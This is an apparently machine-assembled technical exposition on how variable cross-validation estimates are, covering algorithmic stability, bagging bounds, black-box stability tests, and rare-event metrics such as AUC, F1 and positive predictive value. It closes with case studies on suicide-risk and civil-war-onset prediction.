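Suppose a classifier predicts a non-event for every patient, whatever the training data. It satisfies all three definitions perfectly. If 7% of the population have the event, its error rate is only 7%, but its sensitivity is zero.

A classifier that always predicts "no event" is completely stable, but its score still varies from sample to sample. Its cross-validated error is the share of events in the sample, so the variance of that error is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true error rate. With 500 patients and p = 0.07, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, and about 95% of samples give an error between 4.8% and 9.2%. Only more test cases can narrow this range. Because training adds no variance, the naive interval is valid for this classifier in large samples, but it can still be wide.

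A procedure can also be stable when one case is removed but unstable when a whole fold is removed. Nachum and colleagues' artificial classifier, for example, predicts either only events or only non-events, depending on the number of events in the training data. With 100,000 coin-flip outcomes and ten folds, it switches after every 100 additional training events. Removing one random case changes its prediction in 0.5% of samples, but removing a fold of 10,000 changes it in nearly 40%. Its true error is always 50%, so it has perfect loss stability. The fold scores are still correlated, and the standard error of the overall score is about 60% larger than it would be with 100,000 new test cases.

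Choosing the number of folds by hypothesis stability can even give the wrong number. In the majority-vote example, leaving out a larger fold changes the prediction more often, but the score is generally more accurate with larger folds.

### Different predictions with the same error

Models can also have the same overall error but disagree about individual cases. Nachum and colleagues' learner of exact linear functions has a simple two-class version. Each patient has 100 random yes-or-no features, and the outcome depends on whether an unknown subset of them contains an odd or even number of yeses. The learner picks at random among all subsets that fit the training data perfectly.

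With 90 training cases, at least 1,024 subsets fit, and only one of them is right. Any two different subsets give opposite predictions for exactly half of all possible patients, and every wrong subset has an error of exactly 50%. The final model and the fold models therefore disagree on half of all new patients but almost always have the same true error. The cross-validated error averages almost exactly 50%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, the same as a fixed classifier with that error would have on 90 new patients.

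Ordinary classifiers can behave like this to a lesser degree. For example, neural networks refitted with new seeds can have almost the same accuracy but classify some cases differently. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 20% of cases can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of all cases. Large disagreement between refits is a reason to doubt individual predictions, but it doesn't by itself show that the overall score is wrong.

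A score can be right even when the fold models have different true errors from the final one. Nachum and colleagues construct a procedure whose fold models always predict a non-event, so the cross-validated error is the share of events in the sample. They design the final model so that its true error equals this share, which makes the score exactly right every time. This requires the final model's true error to vary from sample to sample. They prove that if true errors vary little, an accurate score requires squared loss stability.

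### Averaging models over resamples

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, fits a procedure to many resamples of the data and averages the predictions, as random forests do. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved that bagging stabilises any procedure whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, whatever the data. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, give the bound in a convenient form. Let f(x) be the averaged risk for a new case x, f_−i(x) the averaged risk when training case i is absent, and p the probability that a resample includes a given case. With unlimited resamples,

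(1/n) × sum over i of [f(x) − f_−i(x)]² ≤ p/[4(n − 1)(1 − p)].

For 1,000 cases and ordinary bootstrap samples, p is 0.632 and the limit is 0.00043, so the root mean square change in a predicted risk is at most 0.021. At most 43 cases can each move the risk by more than 0.1, because 44 such changes would exceed the limit. If each resample is a random half of the data, the root mean square change is at most 0.016.

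The bound holds because one prediction can't depend strongly on many different cases at once. Removing case i means averaging only over the resamples that lack it, so

f(x) − f_−i(x) = (covariance between a refit's predicted risk and the presence of case i)/(1 − p).

If cases enter a resample independently, the squared correlations between the predicted risk and the presence of each case sum to at most 1. A risk between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, and the presence of a case has a variance of p(1 − p), so the squared covariances sum to at most p(1 − p)/4. Dividing by n(1 − p)² gives p/[4n(1 − p)]. Ordinary resampling makes cases slightly dependent, which accounts for the n − 1 in the bound.

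Soloff and colleagues tested this using logistic regression with very little penalty on 500 cases with 200 features. Removing single cases changed its predictions by far more than the bound. With bagging, which here averaged the predictions of 10,000 regressions each fitted to a random half of the cases, the changes stayed within the bound. With 1,000 cases, the ordinary regression was already about as stable as the bagged one. They also proved that no one can improve the bound by more than a constant factor without making assumptions about the base procedure.

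The guarantee weakens when the number of resamples is limited. If the analyst accepts exceptions in a further 5% of removals, the permitted change grows by 0.21 with 200 resamples and by 0.03 with 10,000. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the guarantee from removing one case to removing several, as cross-validation does when it sets aside a fold.

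Barber and Samworth extend the theory to any kind of averaging and any kind of change to the data. One extension covers resamples that favour some cases, as an analyst might want when events are rare. If case i enters each resample independently with probability p_i, the bound on the mean square change is the largest value of p_i/(1 − p_i), divided by 4n. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are events. Including each event with probability 0.9 and each non-event with probability 0.1 gives about 90 of each, but it raises the limit on the root mean square change to 0.047, three times its value when every case has a probability of 0.5.

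Their theory also covers missing data, where the analyst averages over versions of the data with additional entries deleted. If 0.1% of entries are missing completely at random, the analyst needs versions with about 10% missing to limit the root mean square change in risk to 0.1, even in the most favourable case.

### What averaging does not repair

The bagging bound is an average over training cases, so one case can still have a large effect. Suppose only one training patient has a certain mutation, and that patient had the event. The base procedure gives new patients with the mutation a risk of 1 if this patient is in the resample and 0 otherwise. Bagging with bootstrap samples gives them a risk of 0.63, which falls to 0 if the analyst removes that one patient. This matters when events are rare, because if a sample of 1,000 has only 20 events, all of them could be among the 43 cases that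 can move a prediction by more than 0.1.

Bagging stabilises predicted risks, and therefore the Brier loss, which changes by at most twice as much as the predicted risk. Yes-or-no decisions can still flip for cases near the threshold. Bagging also doesn't make the training score reliable, because a case can still strongly affect its own prediction. Soloff and colleagues note that for bagging, the leave-one-out error is a better guide to performance on new cases than the training error.

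The bagging guarantee is also slightly too weak for the central-limit theorem with an arbitrary number of folds. With ordinary bootstrap samples, the bound on the mean squared change is of order 1/n, but the theorem requires a bound that shrinks faster than 1/n. Resamples that contain a shrinking share of the data as n grows would satisfy this condition for the Brier score, but each model would then learn from a smaller share of the cases.

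Bagging cannot make an uninformative classifier useful, because the average of many constant classifiers is still constant. Barber and Samworth point out that returning a constant is a trivial way to be stable, and they leave open how much different kinds of averaging reduce accuracy. Scoring a bagged classifier also takes more computation. Ten-fold cross-validation with 200 resamples per fold requires 2,000 fits.

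### How much data a stability test needs

If a procedure is too complicated to analyse mathematically, an analyst can test its stability by refitting it. In *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, Kim and Barber (2021) proved that such tests have little power unless the analyst has far more data than the procedure will use for training.

A procedure is (ε, δ)-stable at sample size n if removing one training case has probability at most δ of changing the prediction for a new case by more than ε. A black-box test can run the procedure any number of times, on real, resampled or simulated data, but can't examine how the procedure works. The test's probability of certifying an unstable procedure as stable must be at most α, whatever the procedure and the population.

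If the analyst has enough data for κ separate samples of n cases, the probability of certifying even a perfectly stable procedure is at most

α/(1 − δ)^κ.

To see why, consider a procedure that is stable unless its training data contain one unusual value, which makes its predictions erratic. Suppose a sample of n cases contains that value with probability just over δ, so the procedure isn't (ε, δ)-stable. With probability about (1 − δ)^κ, none of the analyst's κ samples contain the value, and the procedure behaves just like a stable one. Refitting on resamples doesn't reveal the difference, because the resamples lack the value too. If the test certifies the stable procedure with probability w, it certifies this one with probability at least about w(1 − δ)^κ. Because this procedure is unstable, that probability can't exceed α, so w can't exceed α/(1 − δ)^κ.

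The table gives the highest possible chance of certifying a perfectly stable procedure when α is 10%.

| Permitted instability, δ | Data for 1 sample of n | Data for 5 samples | Data for 10 samples | Samples needed to be sure of certifying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11.1% | 16.9% | 28.7% | 22 |
| 0.05 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 16.7% | 45 |
| 0.01 | 10.1% | 10.5% | 11.1% | 230 |

An analyst with only the n training cases can do barely better than certifying procedures at random 10% of the time. For a procedure trained on 500 cases, certification at δ = 0.10 could take 11,000 cases. But an analyst with 11,000 cases would normally train on all of them, and would then need to know whether the procedure is stable at that sample size.

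A simple test reaches these limits. The analyst divides the data into κ samples, fits the procedure to each with and without one case, and counts how often the prediction for a new case changes by more than ε. More elaborate resampling can't improve on this test when the procedure is perfectly stable and κ is a whole number. Kim and Barber also show that knowing the fitted models are linear doesn't make stability easier to test, because the difficulty is in how the procedure chooses among them.

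Their proof requires infinitely many possible data values, so that some value always remains untried. In *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, Luo and Barber (2024) extended the result to finite data, such as yes-or-no features, when computing time is limited. Thirty yes-or-no features have about a billion combinations. With 500 cases and 1,000 refits on samples of that size, the test can try at most 0.05% of them, and its power at α = δ = 0.10 is at most about 11%. Luo and Barber conclude that exhaustive search is essentially the only way to certify stability without assumptions.

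These limits apply only to tests that must work for every procedure and every population. Mathematicians have proved that ridge regression and nearest-neighbour methods are stable, and bagging is stable by construction. Kim and Barber also suggest that it might be easier to test a weaker property, stability for the sample at hand when only one further case is random. However, a comparison between two procedures can be unstable even when each procedure is proved stable, as the example of two lasso fits showed. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* urges analysts to verify that a comparison is stable before relying on its interval, but they may have no way to do so for complicated procedures.

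Even knowing that a procedure is stable would not be enough to certify its average error. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) examines black-box tests of whether a procedure's average error at sample size n is below a chosen limit. Without assumptions about the population, any such test has little power unless the analyst has many times n cases. Assuming stability doesn't change this, except when the procedure is so stable that different samples give essentially the same model. By contrast, the error of one fitted model is easy to estimate if the analyst has enough cases that were not used to fit it.

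## Why does a rare event make scores so variable?

A data set with 1,000 cases and an event rate of 2% contains only 20 events. Sensitivity is the share of those 20 that the classifier detects, so the other 980 cases don't help to estimate it more precisely. They help little with the AUC either, and the fitted model also depends heavily on the same 20 events. For most purposes, the number of events is a better guide to what such a data set can show than the number of cases.

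### Two events per fold

Suppose an analyst runs ten-fold cross-validation on these 1,000 cases with stratified folds. Each fold has 2 events and 98 non-events, so its sensitivity can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If every model has a true sensitivity of 0.7, these values occur with probabilities of 9%, 42% and 49%. The classifier misses both events in at least one fold in 61% of runs, so a sensitivity of 0 in one fold doesn't indicate a problem with that fold.

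Suppose the ten models together detect 14 of the 20 events. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion in a small sample, runs from 0.48 to 0.85. Even detecting all 20 events would be weak evidence of a perfect classifier, because one with a true sensitivity of 0.86 would do so in 5% of samples. Both calculations treat the 20 results as independent, even though the models share training cases.

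If the analyst divides the cases at random without stratifying, the chance that a given fold has no events is

(900/1,000) × (899/999) × … × (881/981) = 0.12,

or about one in eight. At least one of the ten folds is empty in 78% of random divisions. If the software records the undefined sensitivity of an empty fold as 0, the average falls from 0.70 to 0.62. Dropping the fold avoids this bias but discards the test results of its 100 non-events. Stratified folds avoid both problems.

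A bootstrap sample of the 1,000 cases has 20 events on average, typically between 12 and 29, but only about 13 distinct ones. Out-of-bag testing can use only the seven or so events that the sample leaves out. Drawing events and non-events separately fixes the number of events at 20, but still only about 13 are distinct.

### Why more non-events stop helping the AUC

The AUC is the average, across events, of the share of non-events that have a lower predicted risk than the event. With 20 events, it is an average of 20 numbers. If one event has a lower predicted risk than every non-event, its share is 0, and leaving it out of the test set would raise an AUC of 0.80 to 0.84.

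Let V₁ be the variance of this share among events. Let V₀ be the variance, among non-events, of the share of events with a higher risk. For a fixed model tested on n₁ events and n₀ non-events, O'Connell and Speiser give the variance to a first approximation as

Var(AUC) ≈ V₁/n₁ + V₀/n₀.

DeLong's 1988 method estimates the same quantity and is a common way to compute an interval for an AUC. If the model's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes and the true AUC is 0.80, V₁ and V₀ are both 0.047.

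| Events | Non-events | Standard error of the AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.069 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 980 | 0.049 |
| 20 | 98,000 | 0.049 |
| 40 | 980 | 0.035 |

With 980 non-events, the first term accounts for 98% of the variance. Adding 20 events would cut the standard error by more than a quarter, but having a hundred times as many non-events would barely change it. The 95% interval for the 1,000 cases is about 0.70 to 0.90, the same as for a balanced sample of 78 cases (39 events and 39 non-events).

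Simulations agree with the formula. In *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting*, Minus (2023) found that the number of events, rather than the event rate, determined the bias, error and spread of the cross-validated AUC and the coverage of its bootstrap intervals. *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers* describes 100 simulated samples of 1,000 cases at each of several event rates. The average AUC was about 0.76 at event rates of both 50% and 2.5%, but the standard error of that average was 0.001 at the higher rate and 0.005 at the lower. For a single sample, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 at the lower rate, which is what the formula gives for 25 events.

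With very few events, even a useless classifier can get a good AUC. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, scored random predictions 100 times at each of many event rates. The AUC averaged 0.5 at every rate, but at the most extreme rates the runs above 0.5 averaged about 0.75. A test set with a single event would produce this pattern, because random predictions are then equally likely to get any AUC between 0 and 1. With 20 events and 980 non-events, random predictions get an AUC above 0.61 in about 5% of samples.

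### What the fixed-model formula leaves out

As with other scores, cross-validation adds terms to the variance of the AUC because each case also affects the score through training. These terms can raise or lower the variance, and O'Connell and Speiser show that DeLong's method omits them.

The number of events also varies from sample to sample. Another 1,000 cases from the same population could easily contain 12 events or 28, and a model trained on 12 events will usually rank new cases less well than one trained on 28. DeLong's method treats the number of events in the sample as fixed, so its standard error doesn't include this variation.

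Dividing the data into folds has a further cost for the AUC. The sample contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of an event and a non-event, but ten-fold cross-validation compares only the 1,960 pairs whose members share a fold. The exact fixed-model variance shows what this costs. *Machine Learning Classifiers Do Not Improve the Prediction of Academic Risk* (2018) quotes it from work by Bamber in 1975, and it can be rearranged as

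Var(AUC) = V₁/n₁ + V₀/n₀ + P/(n₁n₀), with P = AUC × (1 − AUC) − V₁ − V₀.

P measures how much the result of comparing an event with a non-event depends on the particular pairing, beyond how easy each is to rank on its own. In the example, P is 0.066. A fold contains n₁/K events and n₀/K non-events, so the third term of its variance is K²P/(n₁n₀). Averaging over K folds divides this by K, leaving KP/(n₁n₀). Using K folds instead of comparing all pairs therefore adds (K − 1)P/(n₁n₀) to the variance.

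This pair-coverage term is larger with more folds and rarer events. For 1,000 cases and the same P, it is about 13 times as large with 20 events as with 500. It still adds only about 1% to the variance in the example, because the term for the 20 events is much larger. It matters when both classes are small, adding about 30% with 20 events, 20 non-events and ten folds.

For this reason, using as many folds as possible is not always best for the AUC, although it generally is for the Brier score of a smooth model. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulations, the cross-validated AUC had a lower variance with five folds than with ten for samples of 250, 500 and 1,000 cases.

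Two schemes compare every pair while still using a single model for both members:

- Leave-pair-out cross-validation sets aside one event and one non-event, fits the model to the other 998 cases, and checks which of the two gets the higher risk. Doing this for every pair takes 19,600 fits.
- Paired K-fold cross-validation divides the events into K folds and the non-events into K folds, then sets aside each combination of one event fold and one non-event fold. With K = 10 this takes 100 fits, and each model is tested on 2 events and 98 non-events.

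O'Connell and Speiser prove that, up to terms that are negligible in large samples, paired K-fold never has a higher variance than stratified K-fold with the same number of repetitions. However, it needs K times as many fits. An analyst could instead use the same 100 fits for ten repetitions of ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, which would remove nine tenths of the extra variance from incomplete pair coverage. With so many non-events, the remaining difference is negligible.

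Extra fits might be more useful if the analyst divides the two classes into different numbers of folds. With 20 event folds and 10 non-event folds, the analyst needs 200 fits, and each model learns from 19 events rather than 18, which reduces the bias from smaller training sets.

For the bootstrap, *On The Smoothness of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators Of Classifier Performance* (2019) proves that the pair-by-pair average Yousef recommends is not equivalent to averaging one out-of-bag AUC per bootstrap sample. The pair-by-pair average changes more smoothly with the data. Averaging one AUC per sample gives a pair more weight when its bootstrap sample happens to leave out few events.

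### Pooling predictions or averaging fold scores

An analyst can pool the 1,000 out-of-fold predictions and compute a single AUC from them instead of averaging the AUCs from the ten folds. Pooling uses all 19,600 pairs, but 90% of them compare risks predicted by two different models.

Pooling predictions across folds can distort the AUC. Suppose a data set has 20 events in 1,000 cases, and a model without features gives every case the event rate of its training data. In leave-one-out cross-validation, a held-out event gets a risk of 19/999, because one event is missing from the training data, and a held-out non-event gets 20/999. Every event ranks below every non-event, so the pooled AUC is 0, although the true AUC of a model that gives every case the same risk is 0.5.

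With ten random folds, the pooled AUC of this model averages about 0.32. A fold with many events leaves fewer for training, so its cases get low predicted risks. Stratified folds all leave the same number of events for training, which brings the pooled AUC back to 0.5. The models still differ, though, and if one model's risks are generally twice as high as another's, its non-events can outrank the other's events even when both models rank their own cases well.

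*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports a large downward bias in pooled AUCs in experiments on real and synthetic data, and calls pooling very risky. Averaging removes that bias, but it has high variance in small data sets and limits the number of folds, since each fold needs at least one event. In the example, the limit is 20 folds and the extra variance is about 1%, so averaging is clearly the better choice for the AUC.

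For the F1 score, pooling is usually better. If TP is the number of events flagged, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms, then

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).

Each of these counts comes from one model's decision about one case at a preset threshold, so adding them across folds doesn't compare one model's risks with another's. With a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) of 1%, the expected totals are 14 detections, 6 misses and about 10 false alarms, which give an F1 of 0.64.

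Averaging the fold scores gives different answers, depending on how the analyst forms the folds and treats empty ones.

| Method | Expected F1 |
|---|---|
| Pooled counts | 0.64 |
| Average over stratified folds | 0.63 |
| Average over random folds, empty folds dropped | 0.62 |
| Average over random folds, empty folds scored 0 | 0.55 |

All four rows describe the same classifier. The averages are lower because F1 depends on the share of events in the fold. A false alarm lowers F1 more when the fold has few events. In random folds, the expected F1 is 0.52 with one event and 0.71 with four. In a fold without events, F1 is 0 if there is a false alarm and undefined otherwise.

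Pooling can make F1 too optimistic if the analyst picks the threshold that scores highest on the pooled predictions. With 20 events, a threshold that happens to catch one or two more of them can look much better than nearby thresholds. Choosing the threshold within each training set avoids this.

### Positive predictive value and tiny false-positive rates

Positive predictive value depends on the event rate p as well as on the classifier:

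positive predictive value = sensitivity × p/[sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)].

Suppose the event rate is 0.1% and the classifier's sensitivity is 0.8. Among 100,000 people, the classifier then detects 80 of the 100 events. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also produces 999 false alarms, so the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the event, is 7%. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, there are about 500 false alarms and the positive predictive value is 14%. A difference of half a percentage point in specificity almost doubles the positive predictive value.

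The AUC reveals little of this because it doesn't depend on the event rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which examines tools for predicting violence, gives a tool with an AUC of 0.70 approximate positive predictive values of 70% when half of the people have the event, 25% when 10% do, and 10% when 3% do.

Estimating a tiny false-positive rate precisely takes many non-events. If the classifier raises 10 false alarms among 980 non-events, the 95% interval for the rate is 0.56% to 1.9%. At an event rate of 0.1% and a known sensitivity of 0.8, positive predictive value could be anywhere from 4% to 13%. With 100 false alarms among 9,800 non-events, that range would narrow to between 6% and 9%. Additional non-events therefore keep improving the estimate of positive predictive value long after they have stopped improving the estimate of the AUC.

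The number of false alarms limits the precision here. In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) point out that at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even 10,000 non-events yield only 10 false alarms, so a few more or fewer change the estimate considerably. They also show that if sensitivity and the false-positive rate both lie within their intervals, the range of possible positive predictive values is no wider than the larger of the two rates' relative uncertainties, whatever the event rate. A rate's relative uncertainty is the half-width of its interval divided by the estimate.

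For example, a sensitivity of 0.6 ± 0.06 and a false-positive rate of 0.001 ± 0.0001 both have a relative uncertainty of 10%, so positive predictive value has a range of at most 10 percentage points. If the false-positive rate is 0.001 ± 0.0005 instead, its interval is narrow in absolute terms, but its relative uncertainty is 50% and the bound rises to 50 points. The actual range is smaller but still reaches 31 points at an event rate of about 0.15%.

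Analysts sometimes discard non-events so that the test set has the same event rate as the population in which they will use the classifier. Brabec and colleagues advise against this. They tested an image classifier on 50,000 photographs, of which 0.1% showed an agama, a kind of lizard, and wanted its positive predictive value at an event rate of 1%. They could either keep all the photographs and put the 1% rate into the formula for positive predictive value, or keep only 5,000 photographs, including all the agamas. The second method's results varied widely over 30 random selections, because each selection discarded most of the false alarms. Both methods assume that sensitivity and the false-positive rate are the same in the two populations.

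Brabec and colleagues also show that a change in event rate can reverse which of two classifiers has the higher F1. Suppose the first has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the second has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At an event rate of 10%, the first has the higher F1 (0.85 against 0.66). At an event rate of 0.1%, the second has the higher F1 (0.40 against 0.14), because the first classifier's false alarms greatly outnumber its detections. An F1 score therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the event rate.

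### Refitting without one event

Having few events also makes the fitted model less certain. In a logistic regression with weak predictors, the variance of a coefficient is approximately 1/[n × p × (1 − p)] if the predictor is uncorrelated with the others and has a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 cases and 20 events, the variance is 1/19.6, which gives a standard error of 0.23. With 500 events, the standard error would be 0.06. A balanced sample of 78 cases would give about the same standard error as the 1,000 cases with 20 events. Tan and Heagerty (2019), in *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes from electronic medical records*, show how less certain coefficients lower a model's AUC on new cases. Copying the events until the classes are balanced doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the copies contain no new information.

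To find out how much the model depends on individual events, the analyst can remove one at a time. For each of the 20 events, the analyst

1. removes that event and repeats the whole fitting procedure on the other 999 cases;
2. records which variables the procedure selects;
3. predicts the risk of all 1,000 cases, including the removed event.

Removing a non-event from the training data usually changes the scores much less than removing an event. Suppose 3 events and 7 non-events share a certain symptom, and the model gives people with that symptom a risk of 3/10 = 30%. Removing one event lowers the risk to 2/9 = 22%, while removing one non-event raises it to 3/9 = 33%. If only one event has the symptom, removing that event lowers the estimated risk to 0, and an ordinary logistic regression that includes the symptom then has no finite coefficient for it.

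If removing an event from the training data lowers its own predicted risk from 0.40 to 0.03, the model gave it the higher risk only because it had been trained on that event. The 20 risks predicted for removed events also give the leave-one-out estimate of sensitivity, with 20 fits instead of 1,000. They can't give specificity, because the non-events are never removed from the training data.

A large change can have several causes, and each needs a different response. The event may be a data error, such as a misplaced decimal point, which the analyst should correct. It may be genuine but unusual. Deleting it would then make the remaining refits agree better, but the model would be worse at recognising such events. Or two variables may be almost equally good predictors, so that a single event determines which one the procedure selects. The overall score may then hardly change, but the analyst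 shouldn't conclude much from which variable was selected.

Small changes from leaving out one event at a time are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because another sample would replace all 20 events at once. For a smooth procedure, such as logistic regression with fixed variables, the jackknife estimates the standard error by multiplying the standard deviation of the 20 refitted results by √19, or about 4.4. If a patient's log-odds has a standard deviation of only 0.1 across the refits, the standard error is 0.44. For a predicted risk of 2%, this gives a 95% range of about 0.9% to 4.6%, before counting any variation from the non-events.

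The jackknife is unreliable for procedures that select variables or grow trees, because removing one event may change nothing while removing two changes the whole model. It can also miss the influence of two similar unusual events, since removing one leaves the other in the data. Bootstrap refits can reveal such cases because they omit or repeat many events at once.

### How many events are enough?

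For a fixed model and a large number of non-events, a 95% interval of ± w requires about

number of events = (1.96/w)² × variance for one event.

The variance for one event is s(1 − s) for a sensitivity of s, and V₁ for the AUC. For the AUC, the table again assumes normally distributed scores.

| Score | Events for ± 0.10 | Events for ± 0.05 | Events for ± 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 0.70 | 81 | 323 | 1,291 |
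| Sensitivity of 0.80 | 62 | 246 | 984 |
| AUC of 0.70 | 26 | 103 | 411 |
| AUC of 0.80 | 19 | 73 | 290 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many events. Estimating sensitivity takes more events than estimating the AUC, because sensitivity depends only on whether each event is detected or missed, whereas the AUC also depends on how highly the event ranks. To estimate a sensitivity of 0.80 to within 0.05, an analyst needs 246 events, which means 12,300 cases at an event rate of 2% or 246,000 at 0.1%.

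The numbers in the table are test events. Cross-validation uses every event in the data for testing, while a single split that holds out a fifth of the 1,000 cases leaves only four. The formula doesn't include variation from training, so an analyst who wants the interval to cover the procedure's average performance may need more events than the table gives.

Fitting a model also requires enough events, and how many depends on the procedure. *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* found in simulations that random forests, neural networks and support vector machines needed far more events per variable than logistic regression before their AUC became stable. Nemeth, Smeets and colleagues (2024), in *Tutorial*, advise against fixed rules for the number of events per variable because these rules have no sound justification and did poorly in large simulations. They recommend newer calculations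 that account for the number of candidate predictors, the total sample size and the event rate.

When determining outcomes takes a lot of work, for example because a doctor has to read each record, the analyst can choose which cases to label. Tan and Heagerty make this choice using an easily obtained indicator of the outcome, such as a billing code. In their example, 10% of patients have the event, and the code is present for 40% of patients with the event and 5% of patients without it. Labelling 250 patients with the code and 250 without it yields 134 events on average. A random sample would need 1,340 labels to yield as many.

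The extra events help with fitting but can be misleading in validation. Patients with the code make up half of the labelled sample but only 8.5% of the population, so Tan and Heagerty weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of being selected. About 118 of the 134 events are in patients with the code and represent 40% of all events in the population, while the other 16 represent the remaining 60%. If the classifier is equally sensitive in both groups, the weighted estimate of sensitivity is only as precise as one from 43 randomly sampled events, fewer than the 50 that labelling 500 patients at random would have provided.

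A sampling plan designed for validation can do better. *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) presents a method to estimate F1 for image categories that make up at most 0.1% of the data. The method uses the labels collected so far to estimate each image's chance of being an event, selects the next batch from the images that matter most for F1, and uses weights to correct for the unequal selection. With as few as 100 labels, its F1 estimate could have a variance of 0.005, or a standard deviation of about 0.07. It achieves this by searching mainly among the images that the classifier ranks highest, so it can miss events ranked very low and slightly overestimate F1.

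## How have resampling estimates fared in studies of rare events?

The formulas for few events assume the test cases are independent of the training data and resemble the cases the classifier will later be used on. Real data often violate both assumptions. Researchers can measure the effect by comparing a resampling estimate with performance on later data, or by repeating a published analysis with its errors corrected.

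### Suicide after mental-health visits

Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, compared several estimates of performance with performance on later visits. They fitted random forests with more than a hundred predictors to 9,610,318 outpatient mental-health visits between January 2009 and September 2014. The models predicted suicide within 90 days of a visit, which occurred after 2,318 of these visits, or 24 per 100,000. The later data covered 3,754,137 visits from January 2015 to September 2017, 710 of which were followed by suicide within 90 days. Because the two periods were three months apart, the 90-day window for every earlier visit had closed before the later data began.

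Coley and colleagues fitted a forest to all the earlier visits and estimated its AUC both by five-fold cross-validation and by optimism correction with 500 bootstrap samples. They also fitted a forest to half of the people and tested it on the other half.

| Forest fitted to | How the AUC was estimated | Estimated AUC (95% interval) | AUC on later visits (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Cross-validation | 0.83 (0.81–0.85) | 0.81 (0.77–0.85) |
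| Everyone | Optimism correction | 0.88 (0.86–0.89) | 0.81 (0.77–0.85) |
| Half the people | Test on the other half | 0.85 (0.82–0.87) | 0.81 (0.77–0.85) |

Cross-validation came closest to the AUC on the later visits. The optimism-corrected AUC was 0.07 too high, and its narrow interval lay entirely above the interval for the later visits, probably because the training and test cases overlapped, as with other flexible models. An analyst who relied on this estimate would also have preferred the forest fitted to everyone (0.88 against 0.85), although the two forests did equally well on the later visits.

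These forests could not memorise single visits, because Coley and colleagues required each final group in a tree fitted to all the data to contain at least 50,000 visits. A group of that size contains about 12 events on average, but those events may come from only a few people, since one person can contribute many visits. The study used one method on one data set, and Coley and colleagues say they can't tell whether the forest, the event rate, the sample size or the number of predictors caused the failure.

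Health systems would use such a model to flag the visits with the highest predicted risks. The table gives sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) for the forest fitted to everyone. The paper labels its PPVs as events per 100,000 visits, but on that scale the PPVs for the top 5%, 10% and 25% would be lower than the event rate among all visits. The table instead shows them as events per 10,000 flagged visits, which matches the sensitivities.

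| Visits flagged | Sensitivity, cross-validation | Sensitivity, optimism correction | Sensitivity, later visits | PPV, cross-validation | PPV, optimism correction | PPV, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 12% | 18% | 15% | 30 | 42 | 24 |
| Top 5% | 34% | 47% | 39% | 16 | 23 | 14 |
| Top 10% | 51% | 63% | 53% | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| Top 25% | 75% | 84% | 72% | 7 | 8 | 5 |

Cross-validated sensitivities were within about 5 points of the later ones, in either direction. Optimism-corrected sensitivities were too high at every threshold, by up to 12 points. Both methods overstated positive predictive value, but most of cross-validation's excess came from a fall in the event rate, from 24 to 19 per 100,000 between the two periods. Multiplying the cross-validated value for the top 10% by 19/24 gives 9.4, close to the 9.1 observed. Even in the top 1%, only about one flagged visit in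 420 was followed by suicide.

The event counts overstate the amount of independent data, because a single suicide counts once for each visit in the preceding 90 days. If the 2,318 events were independent, the 95% interval for a sensitivity of 51% would be about ±2 points. Coley and colleagues resampled whole people rather than visits and got an interval of ±7 points, about what 200 independent events would give. By the same calculation, the 710 later events were equivalent to about 100 independent ones. The apparent match between cross-validation and later sensitivity therefore has a margin of error of about 10 points.

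Two details could have made the cross-validation estimates slightly optimistic. Coley and colleagues scored the chosen settings on the same folds they had used to choose them, although this probably mattered little with only 12 combinations of settings and millions of visits. They also divided the split sample by person, but they don't specify in the main text whether they kept each person's visits together in the five folds.

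The later period is also an imperfect standard. The share of visits by patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, rose from 4% to 11%, and the share with a depression questionnaire from the past year rose from 14% to 43%. A fall in AUC from 0.83 to 0.81 could come from such changes, from optimism or from chance. Patients who stayed with the same health system could also appear in both periods, so the later score may be higher than it would be for new patients.

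### Predicting the onset of civil war

In political science, a dispute over a data set on civil wars went through several rounds of correction. Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2016) argued in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* that random forests predict the start of civil wars far better than logistic regression does. Each case was one country in one year, and 116 of the 7,140 cases (1.6%) were onsets. The forest had a cross-validated AUC of 0.91, against 0.77 to 0.82 for three established logistic regressions. They also reported that, on newer data, the forest predicted 9 of 20 onsets and the logistic regressions predicted none.

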